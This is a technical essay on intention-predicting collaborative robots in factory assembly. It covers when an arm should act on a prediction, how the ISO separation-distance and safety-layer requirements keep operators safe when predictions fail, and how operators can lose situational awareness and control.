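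Some movements are useful whichever goal the operator has. *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization* criticises the usual approach of predicting one goal and acting on it, because software often can't identify the goal in time. A point midway between two bins may be a good place for an empty gripper to wait if it doesn't get in the operator's way, even though, as the earlier example showed, that point is a poor forecast of where her hand will be.

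In other tasks the machine adapts continuously, with no separate moment at which to act. In *A Physical Human–Robot Interaction Framework for Trajectory Adaptation*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a robot predict the next movement of the hand guiding it and adjust its path using both the prediction and the hand's force. They report lower forces between person and robot than with two earlier methods. In such a system the engineer has to decide how strongly each prediction should influence the motion, rather than set a threshold for starting it.

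### Starting, stopping and changing too often

The probability from a predictor that updates 30 times a second may waver between 0.84 and 0.86. With a single threshold of 0.85, the arm would start and stop repeatedly. The controller therefore needs a lower threshold for stopping than for starting.

The same kind of calculation can set the stopping threshold. Suppose the arm is already on its way and abandoning the fetch loses 3 seconds, whether or not the prediction was right. Carrying on is still worth 14*p* − 10, so it is better when *p* is above 0.5. The arm starts at 0.85 and turns back only below 0.5, so small fluctuations in between have no effect. The stopping threshold should be higher if a late reversal wastes much less time than a wrong delivery.

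Smoothing the predictions also helps. Huang and Mutlu's software combined the latest 15 predictions, about half a second's worth, and gave each one 75% of the weight of the one after it. This kept a single stray frame from redirecting the arm, but the newest three frames carry more than half of the total weight, so a tenth of a second of consistently wrong evidence could still redirect it. A minimum duration, like the one-second rule in the wire-connector trial by Huang, Mun and colleagues, provides stronger protection.

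A machine can also smooth the transition. Cacace, Finzi and Lippiello, in *Shared Admittance Control for Human-Robot Co-manipulation based on Operator Intention Estimation* (2018), had a robot arm switch between leading and following a person who was holding it. A neural network classified the person's behaviour from the force of the push, the distance from the planned path and the angle between the two directions of movement. It classified 89.4% of samples correctly for people who hadn't supplied its training data. If it made ten independent classifications a second, that accuracy would mean about one error every second. Cacace and colleagues blended the commands at each switch to avoid a sudden change, which makes wrong switches gentler but not less frequent.

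A controller therefore also needs a limit on how often it changes its behaviour. At the gearbox station, the limit could be one abandoned fetch per assembly step. After that, the arm would fetch only on command until the next step. The arm would occasionally miss a useful fetch, but the operator wouldn't have to work beside an arm that keeps changing direction. These delays and limits must not apply to a protective stop, which has to take effect the first time the safety system detects a hazard.

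### Trials with physical robots

In Huang and Mutlu's smoothie experiment, 24 people each ordered five fruits from a robot arm that anticipated their choices and five from an arm that moved only after a spoken request. The comparison was fair because the second arm began moving within about half a second of the request. The software predicted 67 of 120 orders correctly, or 56%, although an earlier version had reached 76% on recorded data. Guessing would have been right about 8% to 13% of the time.

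| | Average time from request to grasp |
|---|---|
| Arm that waited for the request | 8.8 s |
| Anticipating arm, all orders | 6.3 s |
| After a correct prediction | 5.4 s |
| After a wrong prediction | 7.4 s |

Even after a wrong prediction, the anticipating arm reached the fruit 1.4 seconds sooner than the arm that waited. Many wrong predictions were for a neighbouring fruit, so the arm was already close to the right one. The result depends on this layout and on the arm not grasping anything early, so a wrong prediction may not be harmless where the arm has to put a tray back.

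People's reactions varied more than the times did. Eight participants said they preferred the anticipating arm because it seemed efficient. Two preferred the other one. The first of these found it "freaky" that the robot could almost guess what she or he wanted, and the second had seen the anticipating arm set off in the wrong direction. Another participant said that the arm went for what they were looking at "before I even made a decision". If an early movement influences the person's choice, a prediction may come true partly because the arm acted on it, and the predictor will then look more accurate than it is.

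Anticipation can also help a robot stay out of the way. *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human–Robot Collaboration* (Lasota and Shah, 2015) compared a robot that planned its movements around the person with a standard one. With the adaptive robot, people finished 5.57% faster, a modest saving of about 3 seconds on a one-minute job. Person and robot moved at the same time 19.9% more, and the robot was idle 17.3% less. The average distance between them was also 15.1% greater, and people said they felt safer and more comfortable.

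Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Anticipatory Perceptual Simulation for Human-Robot Joint Practice* (2008), found that anticipation made a joint task significantly more efficient and fluent, but people who worked with the anticipating robot blamed and belittled themselves more. In a factory, an operator might conclude that she is the slow one, and a trial that recorded only output would not reveal this.

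Some adaptations slow work down without any measurable benefit. Tusseyeva, Oleinikov and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms*, tested four ways of controlling a collaborative robot with 48 people. Slowing the robot according to a person's heart rate reduced productivity but didn't make people feel safer. When the robot ignored heart rate, people felt safer if it followed a fixed path than if it continually planned a new one. The robot slowed in response to the operator's heart rate, not a prediction of her next action, but the robot's predictability may matter to people in both cases.

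More recent physical trials mainly show how often wrong actions occur. In the 2025 wire-connector trial, three in ten of the arm's approaches were wrong. At that rate, fetching unasked at the gearbox station would lose an average of 0.2 seconds per fetch compared with waiting. In 2026, Xu, Li and colleagues added a correction in favour of waiting to their assembly robot, which has much the same effect as raising the threshold for acting. It slowed the robot's reaction by a tenth of a second, a worthwhile delay wherever a false start wastes several seconds.

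### Trials in simulation

Some evidence for anticipation comes from people working with simulated robots. Hoffman and Breazeal (2007), in *Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency*, had people build carts in a simulated factory. The person brought the parts, and the robot fetched tools such as a welder or a rivet gun. The robot counted how often each tool had been useful after each state of the workbench, then compared the expected times for three options: fetching a tool, putting one away, or waiting.

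Before the human trial, Hoffman and Breazeal tested the method with a simulated partner. If the partner always brought the same part, the robot began fetching the welder ahead of time on the fifth round. If the partner brought that part only 70% of the time, the robot waited through 12 rounds. In another situation, even after 31 identical rounds, the robot didn't fetch a wrench ahead of time because a mistake would have taken too long to correct. Instead, it put the previous tool away, which was a smaller and less risky step.

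The analysis covered 27 people who each built ten carts, 14 with a robot that only reacted and 13 with one that anticipated their actions. Participants' best times were significantly better with anticipation, but their average times were not. The best of ten attempts is a generous measure, and a factory's output depends on average times. Some participants noticed that the robot was adapting and tried different building orders to find out how it worked, which slowed its learning. More practice might therefore have increased the benefit, but the experiment was too short to show this.

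Other measures improved more clearly with anticipation. The person and robot were both moving 32% of the time, up from 23% without it. Over the last five carts, the total delay between placing parts and the robot using its tools was about 7 seconds per cart, compared with 14 without anticipation. People's idle time didn't differ significantly. They rated the robot's contribution to fluency at 5.7 out of 7 with anticipation and 4.1 without it. A robot can therefore seem much more helpful without significantly raising average output.

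Most of these experiments compared a robot that anticipated people's actions with one that waited or didn't adapt. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) also compared prediction with adapting after the fact, so the advantage it found for prediction can't come from adaptation alone.

The evidence is weaker still when the people are simulated too. In *Improving human-robot-interaction utilizing learning and intelligence* (2020), Oliff, Liu and colleagues used a neural network to predict an operator's performance and adjusted the robots on a production line to match. In their simulation, this reduced idle time and the stock of unfinished parts between stations. Such a simulation can help an engineer find out which costs and thresholds matter before installing anything. But simulated operators respond only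 in the ways the researchers programmed, so the result can't show whether a real operator would work differently once the robot began to match her pace.

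## Keeping people safe when the prediction is wrong

At the pump station, a learned predictor can control when the arm starts moving, within the limits set by the safety functions. It can also make the arm move more slowly or stay further from the operator than those functions require, but the operator must be protected from injury even when the predictor is wrong.

An engineer can check on paper whether a design follows this principle by assuming that every prediction is wrong. The arm then fetches housings the operator doesn't need and swings forward as she leans in. The design passes if these errors only waste time. If they could injure her, the design relies on a prediction where the station needs a safety function.

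### One layer proposes and the other limits

A design that passes this test usually has two layers. In the upper layer, the predictor and planner propose a movement and a speed. The lower layer is a safety function, a part of the control system that engineers build and verify to a stated reliability because its failure would raise the risk of injury. The safety function takes its own measurements, calculates the highest speed permitted at that moment and sends the motors either that speed or the proposed one, whichever is lower. If it permits 0.2 metres per second and the planner proposes 0.5, the arm moves at 0.2. If the planner proposes only 0.1 because the operator seems about to reach across, the arm moves at 0.1.

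The prediction layer and the safety layer must not share a weak point. If both depend on one camera, oil on its lens can make both fail. The safety function therefore needs its own sensor, such as a laser scanner, and settings that the learning software can't change. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the international standard for industrial robot applications, requires checksums and other checks on those settings. A binding annex also sets a minimum reliability for specific safety functions.

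Engineers express this reliability as a performance level from a to e. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that collaborative robots commonly have to meet level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. A predictor that errs as often as the one in the wire-connector trial can't also be relied on to protect people, even though a wrong approach isn't a dangerous failure in itself.

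The safety function can either keep the arm and the person apart or limit the force of contact between them. In speed and separation monitoring, the arm slows as a person comes closer and stops before she can reach it. In power and force limiting, contact is allowed, but the arm moves slowly enough to keep the force below set limits. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) expresses both as a cap on the robot's speed. With force limiting, the cap depends on the moving mass of the robot and on the mass, stiffness and permitted contact force of the body part.

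Neither method rules out every injury. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, ask how a stationary robot can remain safe if someone runs into it. It can do very little, so the designer still has to deal with sharp tools and the height at which the arm parks.

### Calculating the separation distance

Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula for the smallest permissible distance between person and robot:

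*S* = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*d + *Z*ᵣ

- *S*ₕ is how far the operator can move towards the arm while the system reacts and the arm stops.
- *S*ᵣ is how far the arm travels while the system reacts.
- *S*ₛ is how far the arm travels while it brakes.
- *C* is how far a hand or another body part can enter the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- *Z*d and *Z*ᵣ allow for errors in the measured positions of the operator and the robot.

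Suppose the system at the pump station takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm, moving at 0.5 metres per second, takes another 0.3 seconds and 0.08 metres to stop. The last three terms add up to 0.30 metres. The table compares the distance for an operator who may move at 1.6 metres per second with the distance for one who the software predicts will move at only 0.5.

| Term | Calculation | At 1.6 m/s | At a predicted 0.5 m/s |
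|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's travel | Her speed × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m | 0.20 m |
| Arm's travel during reaction | 0.5 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| Arm's stopping distance | Measured | 0.08 m | 0.08 m |
| Intrusion and measurement errors | Sum of three allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Separation distance | | 1.07 m | 0.63 m |

The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218-2:2025 has absorbed it and placed the distance formulas in the binding Annex L. The speed of 1.6 metres per second also agrees with the standards. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) gives defaults for when no sensor measures the person's speed, which are 1.6 metres per second for separations above 0.5 metres and 2.0 metres per second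 below that.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) takes the same two speeds from ISO 13855, a standard on positioning safeguards, but assigns 1.6 metres per second to a walking body and 2.0 to a reaching hand or arm. At 2.0, the distance in the example grows to 1.23 metres, so an engineer planning for an operator who stands and reaches should check which speed applies. The same paper gives a formula for the intrusion allowance at a light curtain: 8 × (*d* − 14) millimetres, where *d* is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. When *d* is 30, the allowance is 128 millimetres.

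If the controller relies on the predicted approach speed of 0.5 metres per second, it keeps the arm at full speed until the operator is 0.63 metres away. That is 0.44 metres too close if she lunges at 1.6 metres per second, perhaps to catch a housing rolling off the bench. Assuming the arm brakes evenly and the measurements are perfect, she reaches the arm after about 0.32 seconds, just before it stops. If intrusion and measurement errors use up the whole 0.30-metre allowance, she reaches it after 0.16 seconds, while it is still moving at 0.4 metres per second.

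The prediction may have been good by ordinary standards. If it is right for 999 of every 1,000 fetches, the distance is still too short once a day at a station that makes 1,000 fetches a day.

The other terms can be wrong too, and they change as equipment ages. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through a case in which the system reacts 60 milliseconds more slowly, the brakes weaken and the sensor's measurements become less certain. Together these changes add 0.956 metres to the required distance, 0.70 of it from the weaker brakes. A robot 2.0 metres from a person had about 0.10 metres to spare before the changes and is 0.86 metres too close after them. At the pump station, an extra 60 milliseconds of reaction time would add 0.13 metres.

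Even without a predictor, the calculation can depend on an assumption about a person's speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses the same formula and calls its result of 0.35 metres conservative, but it assumes a maximum human speed of 0.8 metres per second because the workspace is small. At 1.6 metres per second, the same calculation gives 0.53 metres. A small workspace may well keep people from walking quickly, but they can still move a hand quickly.

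### What the fixed limits cost

The strict formula slows the arm to guard against lunges that operators rarely make. With the braking rate in the example, an arm whose operator stands 0.8 metres away may approach her at only about 0.3 metres per second, and at 0.46 metres it must stop. If she works 0.8 metres away all day, the arm loses 40% of its speed whenever it moves towards her. A team under pressure to meet its quota may then be tempted to bypass the safeguard, which would protect her less than a shorter distance that everyone respected.

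In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) simulated how much safety rules slow a robot. The robot repeated a pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds near recorded human movements. Under the standard rule, which assumed that the person was always moving towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the robot averaged 15% of its planned speed and finished 41 laps. With a controller that also used the person's measured acceleration, it averaged 81% and finished 789 laps, although it reached only 93% of its programmed points.

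The gap between 41 and 789 laps probably overstates the benefit of better prediction. The lap counts differ by a factor of 19, but the average speeds would account for only a fivefold difference. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of prediction, because the predictive controller could steer around the person while the standard one could only slow down on a fixed path. And the recorded person couldn't react to the robot. Even so, the simulation helps explain why researchers want shorter distances.

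A factory can recover some of the lost time without live prediction. One way is to shorten the reaction time, which in the pump example reduces the separation distance by 0.21 metres for every tenth of a second removed. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes another, in which software uses recorded positions to see where people spend their time in a cell. It then proposes new protective zones and compares them with the old ones on cost, cycle time and use of space. This is a safer use of data about operators' habits because an engineer can verify the zones before anyone works with them.

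Bricher and Müller combined the two kinds of limit. When a person came close, their robot slowed to a speed at which contact with the nearest body part would stay within the force limits, so it didn't have to stop. This shortened the cycle by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. They present the system as an uncertified feasibility study. It leaves the stopping distance out of the formula, which is reasonable only if the reduced speed is harmless to whatever body part the arm might hit.

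The method used to measure the reaction time is useful in any factory that relies on cameras. The robot controller flashed a light bulb, and the software had to detect the flash, locate the person and slow the robot. The measurement therefore included every delay from the camera to the motors. The longest delays came when the bulb flashed just after the camera had taken an image, because the software then had to repeat most of its work. The separation distance should be calculated from the longest delays, with a margin added.

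Himmelsbach and colleagues propose a shorter distance when the approaching object is a vehicle, since a collision would then damage only equipment. They tested thermal cameras for telling people from machines, but clothing and helmets weaken the heat signal. If the software mistook an operator for a vehicle, it would apply the shorter distance to her. Relying on this classification therefore has the same problem as relying on a prediction, because the operator is protected only if the software is right.

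### Research on safely shortening the distance

Three lines of research try to use the information software has about a person while keeping some kind of guarantee. They differ in how much they rely on predictions.

#### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains every point that a body part could occupy by a given time. If a hand can move at up to 2.0 metres per second in any direction, then after 0.4 seconds it must be within 0.8 metres of where it started. The calculation needs a speed limit and a measured position, but no guess about what the person intends.

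SARA shield, a safety layer for robots, uses such sets to check each small movement before the robot makes it. The software plans the movement together with a full stop after it, and the robot carries out the movement only if it could come to rest without its path crossing any of the person's reachable sets. Otherwise, the robot continues with the last plan that passed the check, which also ends in a stop. The guarantee therefore holds at every step, provided that the robot starts from standstill, no one exceeds the speed limit, and the sensors and brakes perform as specified.

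This method saves time compared with a fixed zone because it follows individual arms and legs instead of treating everything in the zone as a person with outstretched arms. But the sets grow quickly, since their volume increases eightfold when the radius doubles.

#### Robust safe control

A safe controller calculates a measure of danger many times a second. When the measure crosses a limit, the controller makes the smallest change to the planned movement that brings it back. An early example for assembly comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Proactive Human-Robot Co-Assembly*. A robot held a container and predicted which side a person would need next. Its measure of danger was

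0.35² − *D*² − *λ* × (rate of change of *D*)

where *D* is the distance between person and robot in metres and *λ* sets how strongly an approach counts. The controller intervened when the result rose above zero. With *λ* at 0.2, for example, a person standing still half a metre away gives −0.13. If the gap is closing at 0.8 metres per second, the result is +0.03, and the robot starts to move away although the two are still half a metre apart.

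In one trial the robot correctly predicted which side the person needed but misjudged the timing, and he reached for his block while the container was still turning towards him. The controller in the second layer aborted the movement and the robot swerved aside, which prevented a collision.

The paper claims to guarantee safety, but its evidence comes from five people who each did the task twice. Its formal requirement applies to the distance between the person and the robot, averaged over the positions the person might be in. A required average of 0.35 metres would therefore be met if the person had a 50% chance of being 0.70 metres away and a 50% chance of being in contact with the robot. The controller also ignored the right hand and forearm because the work brought them close to the robot, so a force limit or some other measure would have to protect them.

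The 2026 controller by Parma and colleagues belongs to the same family. It calculates how close the robot and the person would get if the robot braked now, assuming that the person's acceleration stays constant. In tests with a real robot and live tracking, the separation sometimes fell below the minimum while the robot was still moving towards the person, because the person's movement had changed faster than the robot could brake. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger safety margin for such cases, which would help but would also lose some of the time saved.

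#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a predictor's past errors into a safety margin. Suppose a team has recorded 999 movements that it didn't use for training and sorts the prediction errors from smallest to largest. If the 990th error is 12 centimetres, the team draws a sphere with that radius around each new prediction. The sphere will contain the true position at least 99% of the time, whatever kind of predictor the team uses. This guarantee requires exchangeability, which roughly means that the new movements come from the same mixture of people and situations as the recorded ones. A 99.99% guarantee needs at least 9,999 recorded movements.

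Thumm and colleagues calibrated a camera-based predictor so that each sphere would contain its joint 99.99% of the time, then used the spheres in SARA shield in place of the worst-case sets. The typical volume fell by a factor of 7.6, from 0.686 to 0.090 cubic metres. But a joint was outside its sphere 160 times in a million, compared with 5 for the worst-case sets. The calibration aimed for 100 in a million. Differences between people may explain the excess, since the calibration data came from one person and the test data from another.

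Most misses do no harm, because the robot is usually somewhere else. Allowing for this, Thumm and colleagues estimate at most 0.95 dangerous failures per million hours, just within the limit for level d. Such rare events are difficult to estimate, and this figure applies to a person who is in the robot's way for 2.3 minutes an hour. An operator at an assembly station might be in the way for 46 minutes an hour. If the risk rose in proportion, it would reach 19 failures per million hours, far above the limit. Thumm and colleagues also state that a low failure rate isn't enough for level d, which requires protection against hardware faults. Their single-channel system lacks this protection.

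A stricter version of the method, whose spheres had to contain every joint throughout the forecast, looks more promising for factories. The typical volume was still 40% smaller than with the worst-case sets, and only one joint position in a million fell outside. But its largest spheres were about twice as big as the largest worst-case ones, so a robot would sometimes stop when it could have kept moving under the worst-case sets.

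| Approach | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable sets | The arm stops before any point the operator could reach | She stays below the speed limit, and the sensors and brakes work as specified |
| Robust safe control | The arm keeps its distance where it can brake or move away in time | Her next movement stays close to a simple model |
| Conformal prediction | The margin contains her true position at a chosen rate, on average | New movements resemble the recorded ones |

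### Choosing between fixed and statistical limits

Fixed limits, like statistical ones, rest on an assumption. The standard assumes that people don't move faster than 2.0 metres per second, although they sometimes do. Thumm and colleagues removed these faster movements from their test data because of that assumption. A limit learned from real movements might eventually describe the risk better than a fixed number in a standard.

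If one movement in 10,000 is a lunge, a predictor could miss every lunge and still predict 99.99% of movements correctly. Operators' behaviour also changes. After a month beside a robot arm that always waits for her, an operator may cut in front of it more closely than anyone did in the recordings. Software that detects unusual inputs helps only if the dangerous ones look unusual. In a test by Thumm and colleagues, such software filtered out 2 of 436 failed predictions. A fixed speed limit doesn't depend on the operator's habits, and an auditor can check it without retraining anything.

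For now, it is better to keep the fixed limits in the safety function and give the predictions to the planner. If the prediction is that the operator will reach left, the planner can send the arm round to the right, so that she seldom comes close enough to slow it down. Correct predictions recover much of the lost time. If a prediction is wrong, the safety function slows or stops the arm as it would have without the prediction.

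### When the danger isn't a collision

A machine can also hurt someone without moving towards them. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 13855, doesn't cover ejected materials, failing mechanical parts or falls due to gravity. For robot applications, ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) has separate clauses on grippers and other tools, holding position, hazardous energy and unexpected start-up. The two-layer principle still applies, but each action needs its own check.

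| Wrong action | Possible harm | Check that doesn't use the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper opens because software predicts that the operator has hold of the housing | The housing falls on her foot | The gripper stays closed until a sensor confirms that the fixture is carrying the weight |
| The screwdriver starts as she reaches for it | It catches her glove or fingers | The motor runs only while she presses the trigger |
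| The arm brings a bearing of the wrong type and she fits it | The finished gearbox fails and may injure a user | A scanner compares the part with the order before the next step can begin |

Stopping everything after a wrong prediction can be unsafe. If a protective stop cuts the air supply to a gripper that needs pressure to stay closed, the gripper drops the housing. A gripper that stays closed without power avoids this, but it may trap a finger. The engineer has to determine the safe state for each device and give the operator a way to free herself.

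A wrong part is the easiest of these errors to overlook because nothing visibly goes wrong at the station. An operator who receives the predicted bearing at the right moment has little reason to look at it closely, especially if two types differ only in their internal clearance. The check therefore has to come before she closes the gearbox, when replacing the bearing takes a minute and nobody has to search finished stock for the gearbox with the wrong one.

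## How operators lose control and how to recognise it

The safety functions at the pump station can protect the operator from injury, but they don't ensure that she controls the work. An arm that never touches her can still bring housings in an order she doesn't want and at a pace she didn't choose. If the station has an override, an action that stops or reverses what the machine has started, she has formal control. That control is effective only if she notices in time what the machine has changed, understands it and can still alter the outcome.

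An engineer can use a stopwatch to check one part of an operator's control, which is whether she has time to stop the machine. Suppose a robot arm picks up the wrong tray and takes 1.5 seconds from its first movement to put the tray in the operator's way. She is looking at a screw, so she takes 0.6 seconds to notice the arm, 0.5 to realise that it has the wrong tray and 0.8 to reach the stop button. Although the button works, she presses it after 1.9 seconds, which is 0.4 seconds too late.

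The number of overrides is hard to interpret by itself. A week without any could mean that the machine was right all week or that the operator has given up correcting it. The engineer therefore has to look for other signs, which depend on how the operator lost control.

### The same reach, a different response

Unlike a call button, a machine that predicts what operators will do may respond differently to the same action. A reach for the last screw may start the arm on Monday but not on Tuesday, because the response depends on things the operator can't see, such as the predicted probability, the current threshold or the model version. Even a sensible design can cause this. If the arm is allowed to abandon only one fetch per assembly step, as suggested earlier for the gearbox station, a glance that brought a tray a minute ago may now do nothing. This can lead to mode confusion, in which a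 person acts as if the machine were in one mode while it is in another. Much of the research on mode confusion comes from aviation, where crews can lose track of what the flight management system is doing.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, discussed a proposal for computers to change the display to suit the skill the operator was using. She wrote that nobody knew how much operators would be confused by changes they didn't control, and that people needed time to switch between monitoring and controlling even when they chose the moment themselves. She also cited a finding by Enstrom and Rouse that a person must know which tasks the computer is handling, and how. Otherwise the person and the computer have the same problems as a human team that hasn't agreed who does what. At the pump station, the operator and the arm might both reach for the same housing, or neither might.

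There is little evidence from assembly. In the wire-connector trial by Huang and colleagues, one participant felt less safe with the arm that tracked intentions than with two simpler versions. Another felt relatively safe with the version that people guided by hand, "because the robot wasn't moving on its own." Huang and colleagues suggest that the system's complexity may have made people feel less safe. But on average, participants trusted the intention-tracking arm more than the version with no means of recovery. The two participants' remarks show that a machine with hidden rules can unsettle people, but are too few to establish how often this happens.

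An operator who is confused about the mode may pause with her hand in the air, look up at the arm before reaching, or repeat a movement. She may also experiment, as some of Hoffman and Breazeal's participants did when they varied their building order to find out how the robot worked. The first check is to compare the arm's logged responses to every reach at the same step, day by day. If the arm set off after 95% of reaches for the last screw on Monday and 60% on Tuesday, and her movements look the same on video, something in the machine has changed. If the rate is steady, she may not know the rule the arm follows.

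### Falling out of the loop

People who no longer take part in a process lose track of its state, so they are badly prepared to take it over. Bainbridge described this problem in process plants. Operators who control a plant by hand remember their conclusions about what it is doing and what they will need to do next, rather than raw readings. Building up this picture takes time, and some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do it. Someone who has to take over suddenly must therefore act on very little information.

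Watching a machine is a poor substitute for taking part in its operation. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a source that rarely changes. Having operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to correct.

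Unlike someone in a control room, the pump operator works on every pump by hand, so she is unlikely to lose track of the cover she is screwing on. But she can lose track of the work the arm has taken over, such as how many housings are left in the rack and which variant comes next. If the arm stops just as the variant changes, she has to find out both at once. Bainbridge's argument therefore applies more strongly to fetching parts than to assembly.

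In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested the effect with an expert system that automated a navigation task. After the system failed, people who knew less about what was going on and what would happen next (their situation awareness) took longer to decide. How much awareness people lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept over the task.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Because few experiments reported effect sizes, the researchers ranked the conditions and calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. A positive tau means that an outcome rises with the degree of automation.

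| Outcome | Experiments | Mean tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance in routine work | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance but worse performance after a breakdown. The effect on workload fell just short of statistical significance, and the effect on awareness was only just significant in a one-tailed test.

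Six experiments compared automation that supplied information with automation that chose actions, and the trade-off in these was much steeper, with a tau of 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. In a factory, a lamp over the bin the operator will probably need is the first type, and an arm that brings her the tray is the second. But only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. Tau also describes only how consistently an outcome rises or falls, so −0.90 could mean that recovery took a second longer or a minute longer. Most of the 18 experiments used students, and the tasks came from fields such as aviation and process control. The result is a good reason to test what happens in a factory when the arm stops, but it doesn't show how much time the operator will lose.

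The kind of task the machine takes over may matter as much as the amount. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) gave 30 people a simulated control task with several automation failures. Automating its execution helped during normal operation but hindered recovery from a failure. In the meta-analysis, the same experiment shows almost no overall trend after failures (tau = 0.025).

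A slow or confused restart at a station is a sign that the operator has lost control. The engineer can check by pausing automatic fetching at a safe moment and asking the operator, before she looks, which variant comes next and how many housings are left.

### Whether adaptation can bring her back in

Advocates of adaptive systems reply that a machine can also hand work back. *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023), a review of 14 empirical studies, describes how the system is meant to take on tasks when demands are high and return them when demands are low, so that the operator doesn't become bored, complacent or unpractised.

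The evidence on how adjustable automation affects operators is mixed. According to Saghafian and colleagues, Sauer and colleagues found that situation awareness was lowest with fixed automation, higher when the system adjusted itself (adaptive automation) and highest when people adjusted it (adaptable automation). Chen and colleagues found that neither adaptive nor adaptable automation could maximise performance while maintaining awareness. Zhang and colleagues warned that too many adjustments disrupt the operator and harm performance. Six of the 14 studies concerned cars, five aerospace and one shipping. Two didn't specify an industry, and none was identified as a manufacturing study.

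Johnson's meta-analysis also offers the reply some support on the handling of failures, but it doesn't separate adaptive from adaptable systems. There is therefore some evidence that adaptive systems do better than fixed automation, but very little that they do better than systems that leave the changes to the operator.

Returning work to the operator at the right moment is also difficult in a factory. The controller has to recognise when she has too little to do, and the workload estimates described earlier can't reliably show this for a new operator. The controller could instead hand back every tenth fetch, which requires no estimate. That would keep her involved, but she would get the extra work even when she was already behind.

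### A weaker sense of being in control

How much control a person feels she has can differ from how much she actually has. Psychologists call the feeling of causing events through one's own actions the sense of agency. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people to rate it, but they may report what they know about the machine instead of what they felt.

Researchers therefore also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. People tend to perceive the interval between a movement and its effect as shorter when the movement is voluntary than when it is involuntary. In a typical experiment, someone presses a button, hears a tone after a delay and estimates the delay. Researchers usually interpret a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

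*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) applied the measure to automation. Thirteen people supervised a simulated aircraft and had to avoid other traffic. With the least automation, they chose a new heading, entered it and pressed a button to engage it. At each higher level, the software took over another of these steps, until people only watched. A message appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the command took effect and showed whether the manoeuvre had succeeded. The more the software did, the longer people judged that delay to be, and the lower they rated their own part in causing the manoeuvre. For each person, the two measures were closely correlated (−0.84 on average).

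This is weaker support for the measure than it looks. Each correlation used only four points, one per level of automation, so any two measures that change steadily with automation would correlate strongly. The task was different in the fully automatic condition, where people pressed nothing and timed the delay from a light and a sound. At 0.75 seconds, the level of automation made no significant difference, and many of the arm's responses to an operator will be at least that fast. The lower ratings were also accurate, because people had contributed less. None of the participants had particular expertise in controlling an aircraft.

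Researchers also disagree about what causes binding. In 2019, Suzuki and colleagues reported that binding was just as strong when people in virtual reality only watched a hand press the button. They concluded that binding reflects the perception of cause and effect, whether or not the person intended anything. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, suspected that people's estimates had drifted towards the average of the delays, which would hide a difference. To prevent this, they tested 26 people with each delay in a separate block. The true delays averaged 467 milliseconds, but people estimated 271 milliseconds when they pressed the button, 335 when they watched a virtual hand press it and 308 when it moved by itself. Two further attempts, including a direct replication, also failed to reproduce the 2019 result. These findings favour the view that intention matters, at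 least for simple button presses.

Even so, binding may not track how much control people feel they have. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* reports that binding correlated with rated agency at a delay of 200 milliseconds but not at 400 or 600. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* lists poor agreement with ratings among the method's known problems. The effect can also weaken with practice, as the title of *Intentional binding decreases during learning* indicates. A drop in binding during an operator's first month at the station could therefore mean that she is losing control or that she is getting better at the job.

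In implicit interaction, the operator doesn't reach for a screw in order to move the arm, so a weak sense of having caused the fetch is to be expected and may do no harm. It becomes a problem when she wants to change what the arm is doing but no longer tries. It therefore makes more sense to ask her about this directly than to measure her sense of time. Messages about the machine's next move can matter too. In *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, Le Goff, Rey and colleagues found that such messages improved acceptance and performance in an aircraft supervision task.

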